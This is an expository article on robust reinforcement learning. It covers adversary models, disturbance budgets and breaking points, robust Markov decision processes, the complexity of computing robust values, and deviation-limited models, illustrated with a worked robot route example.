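# How much disturbance a learned policy can tolerate: robust Markov decision processes, adversary budgets and breaking points

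## What has to be specified before asking how much disturbance a policy tolerates

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns from rewards how to act over many steps. It learns a policy, which is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, for whatever the program currently observes. Engineers usually train a policy in simulation and then run it somewhere else, where friction differs from the simulation, sensors drift, and someone may be interfering on purpose. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) collects cases that range from patches stuck on road signs to falsified sensor readings that upset the frequency control of a power grid. Researchers who study robustness ask how well a policy performs under such conditions, usually in the worst case. They assume an adversary,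 which may stand for a person, a fault or bad luck, and let it choose the most damaging disturbances within its limits.

We can put a number on how much disturbance a policy tolerates only after specifying a model of the task, where the adversary acts, a limit on the adversary and a definition of failure. Even for the same task and the same two policies, changing the limit on the adversary can change which policy is more robust.

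### The task without disturbance

The standard model of the task is the Markov decision process, or MDP. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) defines it as a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a reward $r(s,a,s')$ for each step, transition probabilities $P(s,a,s')$ and a distribution over starting states. An agent in state $s$ takes action $a$, lands in state $s'$ with probability $P(s,a,s')$ and collects the reward. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. The model of the undisturbed task is called the nominal model.

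A policy $\pi$ may in principle consult the whole history. A stationary policy looks only at the current state, and a deterministic one never randomises. The usual measure of a policy's quality is its expected return,

$$R(\pi,P)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Big],$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The value $V^\pi(s)$ is the return one can expect when starting from $s$. For a stationary policy it satisfies the Bellman equation,

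$$V^\pi(s)=\sum_a \pi(a|s)\sum_{s'}P(s,a,s')\big[r(s,a,s')+\gamma V^\pi(s')\big].$$

The value of a state is the expected reward of the next step plus the expected discounted value of the state that follows. The equation for the best achievable value replaces the average over $\pi$ with a maximum over actions. One can solve either equation by starting from any guess and repeatedly applying the right-hand side, because each pass multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$. Grand-Clément also proves that a single stationary, deterministic policy is optimal from every starting state. Memory and randomness therefore don't improve the best achievable value in an undisturbed MDP, but either may help when there is an adversary.

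Often the only concern is whether the agent reaches a goal. Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024) show in their survey, *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, that the Bellman equation gives the probability of success after a few small changes. One drops the rewards and the discount, sets the value of the goal to 1, and sets the value of states that cannot reach it to 0.

A small example will serve for comparing the different models of disturbance. A robot starts at A and has one decision to make. The short route takes it with certainty to a ledge, L, from which it reaches the goal with probability 0.90 and otherwise falls. The long route takes it with certainty to B1. From there it gets to B2 with probability 0.96, and from B2 to the goal with probability 0.96; at either place the alternative is a fall. Working backwards from the goal:

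- $V(L)=0.90$, so the short route succeeds with probability 0.90.
- $V(B2)=0.96$ and $V(B1)=0.96\times 0.96=0.9216$, so the long route succeeds with probability 0.9216.

The requirement is success with probability above 0.7. Undisturbed, both routes meet it comfortably and the long one is slightly better.

Even here the ranking depends on the objective. If the robot receives a reward of 1 on arrival, discounted by a factor $\gamma$, the expected return is $0.90\gamma$ for the short route and $0.9216\gamma^2$ for the long one, which takes one more step. The short route is better when $\gamma$ is below about 0.977.

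### Where the adversary acts

The survey by Schott and colleagues lists five things an adversary can alter within a single step: the observation, the action, the state just before the transition, the transition itself, and the state just after it. Altering any of these except the observation amounts to changing the transition probabilities the agent faces. Most of the literature covers attacks on transitions, observations and actions.

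An adversary on the transitions replaces $P$ with some other $P'$, just as wet rock on the ledge would lower the 0.90. The policy still receives the true state. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, regard this as the right model for changes in physical parameters such as mass or length.

They themselves study an adversary on observations, which leaves the world alone and gives the policy a false reading $\nu(s)$ in place of $s$. The agent draws its action from $\pi(a|\nu(s))$, while the environment transitions from the true $s$. In their example, a car plans its route from a faulty GPS position and drives into a wall. A false reading does harm only if it changes the action, whereas a disturbed transition directly alters everything after it. In the route example, the robot chooses only at A, so it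 is harmed by wet rock at B2 but not by a wrong position reading there.

An adversary on the actions interferes after the policy has chosen what to do. The policy receives the correct state and issues a sensible command, but the system does something else. *Resilient Strategies for Stochastic Systems* (Grover, Zubia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a drone whose controller commands a move upwards while the wind pushes it to the right.

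Researchers have studied some of these places more than others. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, lists observation attacks among the most extensively studied and attributes this to neural networks' known vulnerability to small input changes. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) describes action robustness as less explored.

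### What limits the adversary

Asking how much disturbance a policy tolerates is pointless unless the adversary has limits. If the adversary can show the policy any state at all, the observations carry no reliable information. Schott and colleagues write in their survey that something similar happens in training, where a policy facing an extremely large set of possible disturbances eventually degenerates into choosing every action with equal probability.

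The most common restriction is a per-step bound, which limits the disturbance at each step regardless of earlier disturbances. Zhang and colleagues give each state $s$ a set $B(s)$ of states that the adversary may display in its place, typically nearby states within the sensor's error. The equivalent for transitions is an uncertainty set, which contains the transition probabilities the adversary may choose from.

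A total budget instead caps the number of disturbances, or their summed size, over the whole episode, so the more the adversary uses early, the less it has left for later. Grover and colleagues cap the number of disturbances. They argue that modelling disturbance as random noise hides fragile decisions by averaging over outcomes, and that assuming an always-active adversary is so pessimistic that it can needlessly rule out efficient paths.

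One can also limit the probability that the adversary intervenes. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* describes a model in which, at each step, the adversary's action replaces the agent's with a fixed probability. It also describes a second model, in which the executed action is always a blend of the agent's action and the adversary's. The second model is more like a per-step bound, because the adversary always interferes but only to a certain degree.

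In the route example, this choice determines which route has the higher worst-case success probability. Suppose an adversary can lower the success probability of a risky step by 0.10. If it can do so at every risky step, the short route drops to 0.80 and the long one to $0.86\times0.86=0.7396$. If it can do so only once per episode, the short route still drops to 0.80, but the long one drops only to $0.86\times0.96=0.8256$, because the adversary can disturb just one of its two risky steps.

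Nor does a disturbance of a given size do the same harm everywhere. Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, describe an agent that has to cross a narrow bridge. In open terrain one could blot out nearly everything the agent observes and it would still recover; on the bridge the same interference makes the crossing practically impossible. They therefore tie the limit to its consequences. In their scheme an attack is admissible at state $s$ and action $a$ only if the best policy adapted to it can still obtain

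$$Q_{\text{worst}}(s,a)+\alpha\,\big[Q_{\text{nominal}}(s,a)-Q_{\text{worst}}(s,a)\big],$$

where $Q$ is the best achievable return after taking $a$ in $s$, "worst" refers to the strongest attack within a fixed radius, and $\alpha$ is the fraction of the gap that must remain within reach. They tried this on a grid world with one rewarded goal and cells that end the episode with a penalty. Planning against a rather large fixed set of disturbances produced a policy so cautious that it avoided the path to the goal. With $\alpha=0.3$ the agent got there. It is a toy demonstration, but it makes clear that too generous a limit can spoil the policy it was meant to protect.

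A limit also has to specify what the adversary knows. An adaptive adversary chooses each disturbance after seeing what has happened so far, so under a total budget it can save its disturbances for when they do the most harm. In their analysis, Zhang and colleagues assume a more limited adversary, whose false readings depend only on the current state and follow a fixed rule. They note that many published attacks fit this description.

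### What counts as failure

Failure can mean lost return, which is a matter of degree. To measure it, one compares the policy's nominal return with its robust value, which is the expected return, or the probability of success, under the worst adversary allowed.

Failure can also mean violating a specification, which a policy either meets or does not. Grover and colleagues consider specifications that require the policy to reach a set of goal states with probability above some $q$, or to stay out of a set of bad states with probability above some $p$. When the long route's success probability drops from 0.9216 to 0.7396, the robot loses about a fifth of its successes, but the policy still meets the first type of specification if $q$ is below 0.7396.

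A specification doesn't distinguish between policies that satisfy it, even if one succeeds with probability 0.71 and another with probability 0.99. Expected return barely changes when the probability of success falls from 0.99 to 0.98, although the number of accidents doubles. A strict specification is therefore better for someone who cares about accidents, while someone tuning a warehouse robot for throughput probably wants expected return.

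### Two forms of the question

Once these choices are made, one can fix the disturbance and ask how much performance is left, or fix the failure and ask what disturbance causes it. This distinction was applied to image classifiers before it was applied to policies. The survey by Schott and colleagues describes both versions for an attacker with input $x$ and model $f$. The attacker may look for the altered input $x'$ that changes the output most while $\|x-x'\|\le\epsilon$, or for the smallest $\|x-x'\|$ at which $f(x')$ differs from $f(x)$.

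Let $W(\epsilon)$ be a policy's robust value against adversaries of strength at most $\epsilon$. Answering the first form of the question means computing $W(\epsilon)$ at a given $\epsilon$. Answering the second means finding the smallest $\epsilon$ at which $W(\epsilon)$ no longer meets the requirement. If disturbances are counted in whole numbers, this smallest $\epsilon$ is the policy's breaking point. A stronger adversary can always do what a weaker one does, so $W$ never rises as $\epsilon$ grows. Anyone who can compute $W$ can therefore narrow down the threshold by trying different strengths.

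On the short route, the requirement of more than 0.7 fails once the adversary can reduce the success probability at the ledge by 0.20. On the long route with every risky step exposed, it fails once $(0.96-\epsilon)^2\le 0.7$, which takes a reduction of about 0.123 per step. With only one step exposed, it fails once $(0.96-\epsilon)\times0.96\le 0.7$, which takes a reduction of about 0.231. The short route therefore tolerates a larger reduction than the long route if the adversary has a per-step bound, but a smaller one if the adversary can act only once.

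The two forms can also rank policies differently under the same adversary. A policy with a high nominal value may stay ahead under mild disturbance but fail early as the disturbance grows. When every risky step is exposed, the long route still has the higher value at a reduction of 0.01 per step (0.9025 against 0.89), but it is the first to violate the requirement as the reduction increases.

### Fixing the policy or choosing it

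Fix the policy first, say as "take the short route". The adversary is now the only party with decisions left to make. It faces states, a set of permitted disturbances in each state, probabilities for what follows, and a reward equal to the agent's loss. That is an ordinary MDP with the adversary as its agent. Grover and colleagues carry out the construction literally: in every state they delete all of the agent's actions except the one the policy picks, and they leave the disturbances in place. For false observations, Zhang and colleagues obtain the Bellman equation

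$$V(s)=\min_{\hat s\in B(s)}\sum_a \pi(a|\hat s)\sum_{s'}P(s,a,s')\big[r(s,a,s')+\gamma V(s')\big],$$

which differs from the equation for an undisturbed policy only in the false reading $\hat s$ and the minimum over it. Repeated application converges here too.

The reduction requires that the policy depend only on the current state, or that its memory be made part of the state. It also requires that the adversary's choice in one state leave its choices in other states free. Without this second condition, evaluating even a fixed policy can be NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast on all instances. Grand-Clément shows this with an MDP that has a single action in every state, and so only one possible policy. Its worst-case return reaches a certain value exactly when a given graph contains a closed tour that visits every vertex exactly once, and deciding whether such a tour exists is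 NP-hard. A total budget also ties the adversary's choices together, but adding the remaining budget to the state restores an ordinary MDP.

When choosing a policy, the designer wants the one whose worst case is best, $\max_\pi\min_\nu J(\pi,\nu)$, where $J$ is the performance of policy $\pi$ against adversary $\nu$. This is a two-player zero-sum game, since whatever one side gains the other loses. For an adversary that picks transition probabilities, Suilen and colleagues add a state $(s,a)$ in which the adversary moves after the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. In the route example with 0.10 off every risky step, the short route scores 0.80 and the other 0.7396, so the designer switches to the short route, which was the worse choice in the nominal model.

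Training against the current policy's worst disturbance does not guarantee robustness, because the new policy may have a different worst disturbance. The solution may also take a different form than in an ordinary Markov decision process. Zhang and colleagues prove that, under attacks on observations, a randomised policy can do better than any deterministic one, and that sometimes no stationary policy is best from every state.

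## Robust Markov decision processes: the worst case over a set of transition probabilities

A robust Markov decision process models an adversary that acts on the transitions. Researchers call this adversary "nature" because it usually represents ignorance about the environment rather than an opponent.

Grand-Clément dates the idea to a 1973 paper by Satia and Lave. In 2000 Givan, Leach and Dean studied MDPs in which each transition probability is known only to lie between a lower and an upper bound. In 2005 Iyengar and, independently, Nilim and El Ghaoui extended dynamic programming to the case where nature chooses the transition probabilities separately for every state and action. Dynamic programming computes each state's value from the values of its successors. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem worked out in 2013 how the policies and the computing time change when nature's choices depend on each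 other.

### The model

A robust MDP keeps the states, actions, rewards and discount factor of an ordinary one. In place of $P$ it has an uncertainty set $\mathcal{P}$, and the designer looks for the policy that attains

$$\max_\pi\min_{P\in\mathcal{P}}R(\pi,P).$$

The designer commits to $\pi$, and nature then picks $P$ knowing what $\pi$ is. The inner minimum is the policy's robust value.

The set often comes from data. An engineer who has recorded how often action $a$ in state $s$ led to each successor can compute an estimate $\hat P$ and include in the set every $P$ whose entries lie within some $\epsilon$ of it, with a smaller $\epsilon$ where there are more observations. Grand-Clément points out that a policy optimised for $\hat P$ alone may do badly at a $P$ quite close to it, because the return depends on the transition probabilities in a complicated way.

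### The robust Bellman equation

Suppose nature may choose the distribution over successors separately for each state and action, from a set $\mathcal{P}_{s,a}$. The best robust value then satisfies

$$V(s)=\max_a\min_{p\in\mathcal{P}_{s,a}}\sum_{s'}p(s')\big[r(s,a,s')+\gamma V(s')\big].$$

The inner minimum is the only change from the ordinary Bellman equation, and it doesn't prevent convergence. If two guesses $V$ and $W$ differ by at most $d$ in any state, then for a fixed action and a fixed $p$, the sums they produce differ by at most $\gamma d$, since averaging cannot enlarge the gap and discounting shrinks it. The minimum over $p$ and the maximum over $a$ preserve this bound, because if every number in a collection moves by at most $\gamma d$, so do the smallest and the largest. Such an operation is called a contraction. It has exactly one fixed point, and repeated application converges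 to it from any starting guess.

Reducing the error by a factor of 100 takes 44 passes at $\gamma=0.9$ and 459 at $\gamma=0.99$. Grand-Clément also gives a stopping rule that doesn't require knowing the solution. Once a pass changes no value by more than $\epsilon(1-\gamma)$, the values are within $\epsilon$ of the solution. Choosing the best action according to these values lowers the robust value by at most $2\epsilon\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ from the optimum.

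This argument relies on $\gamma<1$. For undiscounted objectives such as reaching a goal, Suilen and colleagues explain that researchers often also assume that every member of the set allows the same transitions. Nature can then change how likely a fall is, but not whether one is possible.

### Finding nature's best choice by sorting

Each pass has to solve the inner minimum for every state and action. If the set consists of intervals, one for each transition probability, sorting is enough. Suilen and colleagues give the procedure:

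1. Sort the successors from the lowest value to the highest.
2. Give each successor its lower bound. Whatever is missing from a total of 1 is the free probability.
3. Raise the worst successor to its upper bound, then the next worst, and so on until the free probability runs out. The successor at which it runs out gets the remainder.
4. Leave all better successors at their lower bounds.

In one example, a robot takes a step on a slope and may fall, slide back to a spot from which it succeeds with probability 0.8, or reach the goal.

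| Outcome | Value | Interval | Nominal probability | Nature's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall | 0 | 0.02 to 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Slide back | 0.8 | 0.03 to 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| Goal | 1 | 0.75 to 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.75 |

The lower bounds add up to 0.80, leaving 0.20 to distribute. Raising the fall to its upper bound uses 0.13. The remaining 0.07 goes to sliding back, which stays below its upper bound. The value of the step drops from 0.936 to 0.83. Sorting in the opposite order gives the best case.

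A similar method works for an $L_1$ set, which limits the sum of the absolute changes in the probabilities to $d$. Any probability that nature moves counts twice, once where it leaves and once where it arrives, so nature can move up to $d/2$. It takes this from the best successor, then from the next best if the best runs out, and adds it to the worst. With $d=0.2$ in the example, the probability of a fall rises to 0.15, the probability of reaching the goal drops to 0.78, and the value is 0.836.

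### The route example

The earlier comparison of the two routes, with 0.10 off every risky step, is a small robust MDP in which the probability of a fall at each of L, B1 and B2 may rise independently by up to 0.10. Each step has only two outcomes, so the worst case is the full increase at every step. The success probability is then 0.80 on the short route and 0.7396 on the long one, so the robust Bellman equation selects the short route at A. This choice lowers the success probability by 0.0216 if nothing goes wrong and raises it by 0.0604 in the worst case. If the permitted increase at each place is $\epsilon$, the routes tie in the worst case when $0.90-\epsilon=(0.96-\epsilon)^2$, at $\epsilon\approx0.024$. If the fall probabilities are known more precisely than that, the long route is better even in the worst case.

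### Rectangular sets, and sets that link nature's choices

In the calculation, raising the fall probability at B1 did not restrict the choice of probabilities at B2. An uncertainty set with this independence is called rectangular, because in a rectangle any permitted $x$ can be paired with any permitted $y$. The set is $(s,a)$-rectangular if the transition probabilities for each state and action can be chosen independently of all the others. It is $s$-rectangular if the choices are independent between states but may be linked between actions within a state, for instance because the same patch of ice affects both walking and running. If choices in different states restrict each other, the set is non-rectangular.

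The form of an optimal policy and the difficulty of evaluating a policy depend on the kind of set and on whether it is convex, meaning that every blend of two members is also a member. Suilen and colleagues tabulate the results of Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem for discounted rewards and a nature that picks its probabilities once. In their table, "polynomial" and "NP-hard" describe how hard it is to compute a given policy's robust value.

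| Nature's choices | Convex set | Non-convex set |
|---|---|---|
| $(s,a)$-rectangular | Stationary, deterministic policy suffices; polynomial | Stationary, deterministic policy suffices; NP-hard |
| $s$-rectangular | Stationary policy suffices but may have to randomise; polynomial | Policy may need memory and randomness; NP-hard |
| Non-rectangular | Policy may need memory and randomness; NP-hard | Policy may need memory and randomness; NP-hard |

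Non-convexity need not be a practical obstacle in an $(s,a)$-rectangular model. If each $\mathcal{P}_{s,a}$ is a short list of distributions, one can find the worst one by checking them all.

Randomising helps under $s$-rectangularity only because nature is assumed to know the policy but not to see which action it has just drawn, a convention that, according to Suilen and colleagues, papers often leave implicit. In their example, an agent chooses between actions $a$ and $b$, and a single number $x$ between 0.1 and 0.9 is both the probability that $a$ leads to one outcome and the probability that $b$ leads to the other. If nature sees the action first, it sets $x$ to 0.9 against $a$ and to 0.1 against $b$, and the agent expects 55 either way. If nature has to set $x$ without seeing the action, the agent can expect 75. Outcomes worth 50 and 100 reproduce these figures. An agent that tosses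 a fair coin between $a$ and $b$ then expects 75 whatever $x$ is, while an agent that always plays $a$ still expects only 55, since nature knows the policy.

The Bellman equation for $s$-rectangular sets therefore optimises over probabilities of actions:

$$V(s)=\max_{\pi(\cdot|s)}\min_{P_s\in\mathcal{P}_s}\sum_a\pi(a|s)\sum_{s'}P_s(a,s')\big[r(s,a,s')+\gamma V(s')\big].$$

The robust Bellman update is still a contraction, but each pass now requires solving a small game in every state. An optimal policy can require irrational probabilities, even in a small problem. Grand-Clément gives an example with two states, two actions, rewards of 0 and 1 and a discount factor of one half, in which the only optimal stationary policy plays one of the actions with probability $\sqrt3-1$, about 0.73.

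Memory helps when the policy can find out what nature has chosen. In another of Grand-Clément's examples, an agent repeatedly chooses between the same two actions. One leads to a state with a reward of 1 and the other to a state with no reward, and nature decides at the start which is which. The best stationary policy picks an action at random with equal probability every time and succeeds half the time. A policy with memory can pick at random once, observe the resulting state, and from then on take the action that leads to the reward. At $\gamma=0.9$, this raises the robust value from 2.37 to 4.29. The uncertainty set is $s$-rectangular but not convex, because it contains only these two possibilities and no mixtures of them. Adding all the mixtures would let nature choose the equal one, under which each action leads to the reward half the time. The agent would then have nothing to learn,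 and picking at random every time would again be optimal.

The robust Bellman equation for a non-rectangular set still has exactly one solution, but that solution is no longer the robust value. In the route example, suppose the increases in fall probability at L, B1 and B2 may add up to at most 0.10, as they might if one bound applied to the total estimation error. The worst case for the long route puts the whole increase on one step, which gives a value of 0.8256, the same as when nature could act only once. The Bellman equation treats each state separately, so it allows an increase of 0.10 at both B1 and B2 and gives 0.7396. This is a valid lower bound, but it leads to the wrong choice because it is below the short route's 0.80.

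The robot can do better still by randomising at A. If it takes the short route with probability $x$, nature can reduce its success probability by $0.10x$ by acting at L or by $0.096(1-x)$ by acting at B1 or B2, but not both. At $x\approx0.49$ these reductions are equal, and the robot's worst-case success probability is 0.862, higher than with either route alone. Randomising helps because nature's choices are linked across states. Limits on how often the environment may deviate also link them.

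Grand-Clément proves that the Bellman equation's solution gives the right robust value for all rewards, discount factors and starting distributions only if the convex hull of the uncertainty set is $s$-rectangular. He also explains why this requirement is natural. The return depends on the policy and on the transition probabilities in much the same way, yet optimising over policies is easy and optimising over an arbitrary $\mathcal{P}$ is hard. The two problems differ because the set of policies is itself rectangular, meaning that the choice of action in one state never restricts the choice in another.

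### Whether nature may change its mind

So far nature has picked one $P$ and kept it. This static nature suits an unknown constant, such as the robot's mass. Disturbances that change over time, such as gusts of wind, need a time-varying nature, which may pick a new member of the set at every step based on everything that has happened so far. A time-varying nature can also pick the same $P$ at every step, so it is at least as damaging as a static one.

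For $(s,a)$-rectangular sets, a nature that varies its choice of transition probabilities over time does no more damage than one that keeps it fixed. Iyengar showed this in 2005 for stationary policies, and Grand-Clément proves it for a nature that remembers the whole history and sees each action before responding. Against a fixed stationary policy, nature faces an ordinary MDP, where memory doesn't help, so it gains nothing by varying its choice. The same holds for convex $s$-rectangular sets if nature moves without seeing the latest action.

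Because of this equivalence, someone who computes a robust value for a fixed but unknown parameter also gets a guarantee against an adaptive adversary that disturbs every step, provided the set is $(s,a)$-rectangular. In the route example, 0.7396 is the right figure for the long route whether the rock at B1 and B2 has always been wetter than the map shows or somebody pours water on each ledge as the robot arrives.

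For non-rectangular sets, the worst-case return can be much lower when nature can change the transition probabilities over time than when it must keep them fixed. Grand-Clément's example has two states and no decisions, and the agent earns 1 whenever it stays where it is. The set consists of two extremes, one where every transition leads to the first state and one where every transition leads to the second, and all mixtures of them. If nature alternates between the extremes, the agent moves every time and earns nothing. If nature must keep to one mixture, the agent sometimes stays put, and its return is at least 4.99 at $\gamma=0.9$.

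The shared limit of 0.10 in the route example disappears in the same way. If nature picks afresh from that set at every step, it can use the full 0.10 at B1 and again at B2, and the long route is back at 0.7396. A limit meant for a whole episode has to be enforced across all its steps, because building it into the set from which nature chooses at each step is not enough.

### How hard the computation is

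Repeatedly applying the Bellman equation gives good approximations for rectangular sets, but whether the exact value can be computed efficiently was an open question for a long time. Linear programming solves ordinary MDPs exactly, but its natural analogue for robust MDPs is not convex, as Iyengar noted, so researchers have turned to policy iteration. This method computes the robust value of the current policy, switches each state to the action with the best worst case, and repeats until the policy stops changing.

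Theorists aim for a strongly polynomial algorithm, in which the number of arithmetic operations depends only on the number of states and actions, not on how many digits the probabilities have. Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Strongly Polynomial Time Complexity of Policy Iteration for L_∞ Robust MDPs*, proved that policy iteration is strongly polynomial for $(s,a)$-rectangular $L_\infty$ sets, where no single probability may differ from its estimate by more than a given radius, when the discount factor is fixed. A 2021 paper had claimed polynomial time for such sets, citing a result on two-player games. That claim failed because the known translation into a game gives nature one action for every corner of the uncertainty set, and an $L_\infty$ set can have exponentially many corners. The translation also doesn't cover $s$-rectangular sets, which the claim included.

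Asadi, Montaseri and colleagues (2026), in *On the Complexity of Discounted Robust MDPs with L_p Uncertainty Sets*, extended the result to $L_1$ sets. They split the problem in two. For any compact $(s,a)$-rectangular set, with $n$ states and $m$ actions, policy iteration needs on the order of

$$nm\,\frac{\log(1-\gamma)}{\log\gamma}$$

rounds. Each round evaluates one fixed policy against nature. For $L_1$ and $L_\infty$ sets they show that this evaluation is strongly polynomial too, again at a fixed discount factor. The qualification matters, because the fraction in the formula is about 22 at $\gamma=0.9$ and about 458 at $\gamma=0.99$.

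For $L_p$ sets with a whole number $p$ above 1, which includes ordinary straight-line distance at $p=2$, the same authors show that deciding whether a robust value reaches a threshold is at least as hard as deciding whether a sum of $p$-th roots of whole numbers reaches one. For square roots, that problem has been open since 1976. Two different sums of roots can agree to a great many digits, and nobody has proved that a manageable number of digits always suffices to separate them. As an upper bound, they place the robust-value problem in the existential theory of the reals, a class that contains NP and whose problems can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory, though possibly not in polynomial time.

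The difficulty concerns exact values, and the contraction argument still gives arbitrarily close approximations. It should matter to an engineer only if a policy's robust value lies almost exactly on the required threshold.

For non-rectangular sets, even a near-optimal policy can be too hard to compute. Many researchers had hoped to avoid this problem with policy gradients, which adjust the probabilities of actions in small steps, each in a direction that lowers the worst-case cost. The method needs only the worst member of the set for the current policy, which is easy to find if the set is a short list. Several papers claimed that it always reaches a near-optimal policy, but Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) refuted these claims, including one of Kitamura's own, in *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs*.

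The counterexample has three states, two actions and an uncertainty set with two members. Always choosing the first action has a worst-case cost of 0.1, and always choosing the second has a worst-case cost of 0.505. Yet the second policy is a strict local minimum, meaning that every small change to it increases the worst-case cost. If the method starts there with a small enough step size, it never escapes. This could not happen with either member of the set alone, because an ordinary MDP has no suboptimal local minima when every state has some chance of being the starting state. It happens here because the second policy has the same cost under both members, and any small change to the policy raises the cost under at least one of them.

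Kitamura and colleagues also prove that finding a near-optimal policy is NP-hard for finite sets of transition probabilities in general, so a better step size will not fix the method. They identify cases in which the method works, including when every policy has a single worst member of the set, and when each policy has a well-defined robust value for every state and action, as it does under $(s,a)$-rectangularity. They leave the $s$-rectangular case open.

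### What the guarantee covers

If a policy has robust value $v$ over $\mathcal{P}$, its return is at least $v$ under every $P$ in $\mathcal{P}$. The theorem gives no bound for any other $P$. For example, a robot that takes the short route because that route's robust value is 0.80 has no guaranteed return if the ledge is icier than $\mathcal{P}$ allows.

A set estimated from data may not contain the true transition probabilities. Grand-Clément shows that the probability that the policy achieves its promised return is at least the probability that the set contains them. It can be higher, because the policy may also achieve that return under a $P$ outside the set. With 100 state-action pairs and independent data for each, intervals that are each right 95% of the time are all right together only 0.6% of the time. To be 95% sure of the whole set, each interval must hold with a probability of about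 99.95%, which makes it roughly 1.8 times as wide if the errors are normally distributed.

Rectangularity adds further pessimism, because it allows every one of those widened intervals to take its worst value at the same time. Consider a route with ten steps like those at B1 and B2. It succeeds with probability 0.66 in the nominal model and 0.22 in the rectangular worst case, whether or not the ten errors are related. The low figure may be realistic if the errors have a common cause, such as rain, but independent estimation errors are very unlikely to all be as large as possible and all in the harmful direction.

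*Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (Wang and Si, 2026) argues that realistic uncertainty often isn't rectangular. A confidence region from maximum likelihood, the usual method of fitting a model to data, limits the error in the whole transition table at once, so a large error in one place leaves less room for errors elsewhere. In medicine, a patient's genetic background may influence many transitions together. Replacing such a set with the smallest rectangular set that contains it keeps the guarantee valid and allows dynamic programming, but it lowers the guaranteed value and sometimes, as with the shared limit of 0.10, leads to the wrong policy.

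Wang and Si also consider sets without rectangularity, when nature is static and only the long-run average reward counts. They show that a policy is optimal in the robust sense if it learns the environment well enough that its average shortfall against the best policy for the true $P$ shrinks to zero over time, for every $P$ in the set. Learning can sacrifice a lot of reward in the short run, so they construct a policy that starts with the best response to the worst-case model, continually tests whether the observed transitions fit that model, and switches to learning when they don't. This keeps the cumulative expected shortfall against the robust average reward bounded over any horizon.

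Their result assumes that the agent can recover from its mistakes, which roughly means that it can get from any state that matters to any other. Wang and Si give an example without this property in which every policy's losses keep growing in proportion to time. The robot on the ledge is in the same position because it can't use what it learns from falling once.

### Choosing among equally robust policies

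The max-min objective scores policies only by their worst case, so policies often tie. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Abate, Badings and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example. From a starting state, one action leads to a rewarding state with probability $\xi$ and another leads there with probability $2\xi$, where $\xi$ can be anything from 0 to 0.5. In the worst case $\xi$ is 0 and neither action reaches the rewarding state, so all policies have a robust value of zero. The second action is still the better choice, because it is strictly better for every other $\xi$.

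Abate and colleagues say that one policy strictly dominates another if it does at least as well under every $P$ in the set and better under at least one. A policy is best-effort if no other policy strictly dominates it. They prove that for every $s$-rectangular set, at least one policy is both best-effort and optimal in the worst case. To find one, they first compute the policies with the highest robust value. If several remain, they keep those that do best under the most favourable $P$. If ties remain, they compare how quickly each policy's value improves as $P$ moves away from the worst case and towards the best.

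The experiments used grid worlds in which every move came in two versions. One slipped with a fixed probability $p$, and the other with an unknown probability of at most $p$. The two are equally good in the worst case, but only the second is best-effort. PRISM, a program for verifying probabilistic models, broke the ties largely according to the order in which the actions appeared in the input file. It chose the best-effort version in 85 to 90% of states when that version came first, and in 21 to 23% when it came last. With the extra step, the figure was always 100%. On the largest grids, with 10,000 states, the extra step raised the running time from about 49 to 54 seconds in one configuration, and by similar amounts in the others.

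There is therefore little reason not to use the method, but it only breaks exact ties in worst-case performance. It will never accept a slightly worse worst case for a large gain in ordinary conditions. Abate and colleagues name near-ties as a subject for future work. In the route example with increases of up to 0.10, the short route has the better worst case, so the best-effort criterion does not affect the choice.

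Two policies with the same worst case may both be best-effort. At the increase of about 0.024 where the two routes are equally robust, the short route is better if only the steps at B1 and B2 have deteriorated, and the long route is better if nothing has. Neither dominates the other, so both are best-effort. The procedure would select the long route because its best case is 0.9216, compared with 0.90 for the short route. That choice is sensible if conditions are expected to be close to nominal, but dominance alone doesn't require it.

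## Limiting how often the environment may deviate

A rectangular uncertainty set lets every state take its worst transition probabilities at once. *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice* (Mannor, Mebel and Xu, 2012) argues that this rarely happens in practice. In its model, each state $s$ has nominal parameters and a set $\mathcal{U}_s$ of alternatives, but the environment may depart from the nominal parameters at most $D$ times. The model is an ordinary MDP when $D=0$ and a rectangular robust MDP when $D$ is so large that the limit never applies. The survey *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (2024) traces the idea to Bertsimas and Sim, who in 2004 limited how many coefficients of an optimisation problem could be wrong at once.

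### Deviating states and deviating steps

"At most $D$ times" can mean two things. In the non-adaptive model, nature chooses up to $D$ states before the episode starts and gives them new parameters, which then stay fixed. The agent never observes which states were chosen. In the adaptive model, nature sees the current state and the agent's action at every step, then decides whether to deviate, and it can do so on at most $D$ steps. The agent finds out after each step whether nature deviated.

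Mannor and colleagues illustrate the difference with a system that can move from one state to either of two others, where nature is allowed one deviation. An adaptive nature disturbs whichever state the system reaches, while a non-adaptive nature must choose which of the two to disturb before the move. Suppose the two states are equally likely and the agent succeeds from either with probability 0.96, or 0.86 after a deviation. The non-adaptive nature lowers the overall success probability to 0.91, and the adaptive one lowers it to 0.86.

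Repeated visits can reverse the comparison between adaptive and non-adaptive natures. If a robot has to cross the same patch of rock ten times, a non-adaptive nature can make the patch worse for all ten crossings with a single deviation, and the robot succeeds with probability $0.86^{10}\approx0.22$. An adaptive nature needs a separate deviation for each crossing it makes worse, so with one deviation the robot's probability of success is $0.86\times0.96^9\approx0.60$.

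In the route example with one deviation of 0.10, randomising at A helps against a non-adaptive nature, just as it did under the shared limit of 0.10. It does not help against an adaptive nature, which can wait to see which route the robot takes before deviating.

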